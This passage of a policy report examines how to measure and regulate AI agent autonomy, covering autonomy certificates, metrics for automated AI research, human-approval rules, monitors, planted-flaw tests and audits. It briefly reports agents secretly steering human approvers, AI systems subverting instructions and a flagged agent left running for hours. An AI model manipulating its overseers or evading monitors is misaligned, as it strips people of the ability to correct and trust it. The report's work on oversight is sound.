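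The Act gives numbers for some other criteria. For example, it presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A company can check whether it has passed that threshold, but two evaluators could assign the same model different levels of autonomy without either breaking the rules.

The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems to be proportionate to their risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The lack of a scale does less harm here, since the company has to justify particular safeguards for a particular system.

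### Britain's self-driving test

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets its own test rather than using SAE's levels. A vehicle passes if it can travel safely and legally while its equipment, not a person, controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. If the government then authorises the vehicle, a company must take responsibility for how it drives.

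The Act separates journeys that need a "user-in-charge", who must be in the vehicle and able to take control, from those that don't. While the vehicle is driving itself, the user-in-charge is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives. This immunity lasts only for a limited time after the vehicle asks the user to take over.

An SAE level 2 feature fails the test because the driver has to watch the road. A level 3 feature could pass, with a user-in-charge. Level 4 features can fall into either of the Act's categories, since a motorway feature may need someone to drive after the exit, while a driverless shuttle doesn't. The levels are therefore a rough guide to the Act's categories.

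J3016 levels are also no substitute for authorisation. A level depends on what the manufacturer designed the feature to do, whereas the British authorisation test also requires that the vehicle can do it safely and legally. A manufacturer could correctly call a dangerous feature level 4, but the feature would still fail the test.

### Autonomy certificates

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose that outside bodies issue autonomy certificates for agents. Each certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and working environment. The issuer could be a government agency, a nonprofit such as METR or a private company.

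The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The issuer would then run private tests. If the agent passed, other developers and agents could read the certificate in its metadata. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent or its environment, although a minor change could get a faster review.

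Certificates could help people who combine agents from different developers. In a system of only level 1 agents, every agent waits for instructions, while a system of only level 5 agents may communicate so little that people struggle to steer or audit it. Evaluators could also use a certificate to decide what to test, such as long-term planning in a level 4 agent or how a level 3 agent decides when to consult its user.

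It is hard to prove that an agent never exceeds its certified level. If an agent asks for consent before all of 300 consequential actions in a test, it could still fail to ask in up to 1% of cases. Frequent updates are also a problem, because each new tool could invalidate the certificate. A buyer might also mistake the level for a safety rating. Feng, McDonald and Zhang point out that an agent that can earn money alone poses similar risks to one that needs a single approval to do so. They also leave open how to stop approvers from consenting automatically. A certificate is therefore most useful as a checked description of how an agent is supposed to work with its user.

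### Measures for automated AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (March 2026) proposes 14 metrics, including capital's share of research spending. Chan and colleagues are especially interested in the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen this gap if agents produce work faster than people can review it. It could also narrow the gap by giving researchers more time for review, or because agents leave more detailed records than people do.

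Chan and colleagues suggest dividing up the work:

- Companies could start with how researchers spend their time, which permissions agents have and how often staff use AI in high-stakes decisions.
- Governments could collect sensitive figures confidentially, such as how companies divide their computing power and how often AI systems subvert their instructions.
- Outside researchers could estimate staff numbers and computing use from public sources.

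In their view, no single metric is good enough, but some combinations would be informative. For instance, it would be a serious warning if staff used AI in more high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments might receive some figures only as industry-wide totals, to protect commercial secrets. That would probably make companies more willing to report, but a total could hide the company a regulator most needs to know about.

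### When a total hides AI-led research

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) are also concerned about totals. They work at Apollo Research, which tests advanced AI systems for dangerous behaviour. They use "handoff" to mean the gradual transfer of AI research to AI agents. Handoff would be complete when no person directs, carries out, reviews or authorises any of the work.

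They argue that a company's overall share of AI-led work can hide lines of research in which AI leads every task. Suppose two companies each have ten lines of research with ten tasks in each, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks. At one company, AI leads two or three tasks in every line. At the other, it leads all the tasks in two lines and six tasks in a third line. Both companies report 26%, the figure on Anthropic's index, but only the second has any line in which AI leads every task.

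Pistillo and colleagues would therefore have companies report the automation level of each category of task and flag any line in which AI leads every task. This would clearly improve on reporting a single share, but a company could avoid the flag by keeping one minor task under close human direction or by merging two lines. People may also still supervise and approve the results in a flagged line, as they do at level 4.

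Their other proposals would help to show whether that supervision works. They include:

- the share of planted flaws that both AI monitors and human reviewers miss
- the time from an agent's action to a person fixing the problem
- the computing power that agents can use for experiments without asking
- a list of decisions that the company reserves for people, and any cases in which an agent made one anyway.

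An incident at OpenAI shows why response time matters. A monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but another two and a half hours passed before anyone stopped the run. This would count as one event in an intervention rate, just as it would if someone had stopped the agent immediately.

Planting flaws has precedents in other fields. US airport security adds fake images of weapons to screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories must analyse samples whose contents only the tester knows. Pistillo and colleagues concede that people may do better when they suspect a test. They want a US government body to develop a reporting standard, and they want outside assessors to check what companies report. Apollo Research has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors, so it could gain work from such a rule.

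### California's recommendation

On 18 November 2026, California published a report by its Government Operations Agency recommending new AI safety laws (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The report recommends mandatory safety standards, independent oversight, transparency into automated AI research and the power to limit "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

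Accounts differ on what companies would have to report. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the agency recommended mandatory reporting similar to Anthropic's automation levels. But CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes a duty to disclose how much computing power companies use to automate AI development. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* adds that companies would report quarterly and that the state could cap the share of computing power that goes to AI doing AI research.

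Computing power and automation levels are different measures. One agent might use a lot of computing power on an experiment that a person designed, while another uses very little to choose next year's research programme. Computing power is easier to measure, but automation levels are closer to what people mean by autonomy.

None of the recommendations is law yet. Legislators can propose bills when they return on 7 December. Wiblin, who supports the plan, says that governor-elect Xavier Becerra has endorsed standards, outside verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers but didn't mention the cap. A law passed next year would normally take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure would apply as soon as the governor signed it, but would need a two-thirds majority in both houses.

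### Should people have to approve every action?

A legislator worried about autonomous agents might require a person to approve every action an agent takes. This rule would be easy to write into law and to check in the logs, and it would give a person a chance to stop any irreversible mistake. It would also avoid the need to decide which actions are important, a judgment an agent may make badly.

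There is some evidence for such a rule. In Yan's study, people who decided on every action blocked more of the agent's overreach than those who could set standing rules. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers can catch many more unsafe actions when the prompt explains the consequences. People may therefore be able to review agents well, even if they do poorly with today's prompts.

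The case against the rule is largely about scale. In August, Anthropic's online monitor examined more than a billion decisions by agents inside the company. Reviewing each for ten seconds would have taken people about 2.8 million hours, the equivalent of more than 17,000 people working full time for the month. Yan's participants reviewed only 18 actions each, and in Anthropic's test people caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts.

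A badly designed rule could make matters worse. A person who approves thousands of actions may take the blame for an error she had no realistic chance of noticing, while the company can show that it obeyed the law. Employees would also have less time to examine the few decisions that matter most.

It makes more sense to require approval for a short list of consequential decisions. The EU AI Act does this for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For AI companies, Pistillo and colleagues' examples of such decisions include starting a large training run, deploying a model internally and shutting agents down.

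Even then, approval may be a formality. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people chose, 86% of the time, the option that their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. They don't report how often people would have chosen it anyway, so the agents' influence may have been smaller than this figure suggests. A law that requires human approval could also regulate how well people review decisions, by making companies plant flawed proposals among the real ones and report how many their staff reject.

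### Self-reporting and outside audits

Governments can learn very little from a figure if organisations decide for themselves what to include in it. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) describes how the state's agencies reported no high-risk automated systems one year and six the next. The state's prison service had used one of the six for at least a decade. The count rose because the technology department began questioning agencies more thoroughly about their answers.

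AI companies also report different figures. Pistillo and colleagues point out that OpenAI reports agents' success rates by type of task, whereas Anthropic reports automation levels as overall shares. Both companies use Epoch AI's list of research tasks, so a regulator could fairly easily ask each for both figures. OpenAI wants the law to require laboratories to publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up AI development.

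Outside auditors can check whether a company followed its counting rule only if they can see the records. Anthropic plans to give embedded evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. METR's earlier review of Anthropic was more limited. Besides the redactions, Pistillo and colleagues note that a planned check of how much computing power went to safety was dropped partway through.

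CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that two laws the state adopted in September set up a framework for independent auditors and a public register of them. Independence is harder to guarantee when companies choose their own auditors. A METR employee told a state hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so the companies keep working with them. CalMatters reports that the November recommendations therefore include licensing auditors and considering whether state officials should assign them.

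An auditor of Firm C could repeat the firm's checks on a new sample of tasks, but she would need more than the agent's log to find repairs made later.

### Attaching penalties to a number

Companies have a reason to understate autonomy to avoid penalties and to overstate it in advertising. An auditor therefore needs to know what a company will use the figure for in order to judge which error is more likely.

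A company can meet a cap on the share of its computing power used for AI-led research without reducing that research. Suppose a company has 1,000 units of computing power and uses 300 for AI-led research, and the state caps the share at 25%. The company could cut that research to 250 units, as the state intended, or it could add 250 units for serving customers, which would lower the share to 24%. A limit on the amount of computing power used for AI-led research would prevent this, but the state would have to revise it as hardware and software became more efficient.

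Companies could also exploit definitions to get around the cap. If research counts as human-led whenever a person starts the job, a company could hire someone just to start jobs. Wiblin warns that legislators will have to define AI research so that companies can't escape the rule by relabelling their work.

Measurement error matters more once a threshold has consequences. In the earlier example of a human check on Anthropic's index, re-rating 200 tasks reduced the estimated share of AI-led work from 26% to about 20%. If the legal limit were 25%, that correction alone would decide whether the company had broken the law. The company would have a strong incentive to look for raters who gave it the lower figure.

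IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* proposes a gentler response than a ban when a company exceeds a threshold. The government would first identify the kinds of automated research that pose severe risks. Incentives would then encourage companies over the threshold to move resources towards safety, society's resilience or new applications of existing AI. Companies would gain less by cheating than under a ban, but the government would still have to choose the threshold and measure the research correctly.

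Regulators can also penalise false or missing reports instead of high numbers. A company that plants errors to test its checks and finds that many are missed should have to fix the problem, but if it is fined for each missed error, it will probably plant easier ones. Comparing several measures makes false reports easier to detect. If a company with 1,000 researchers claims that people closely directed 800,000 tasks last month, each researcher must have directed 800 on average, or about five per working hour. The regulator can then ask for their time records.
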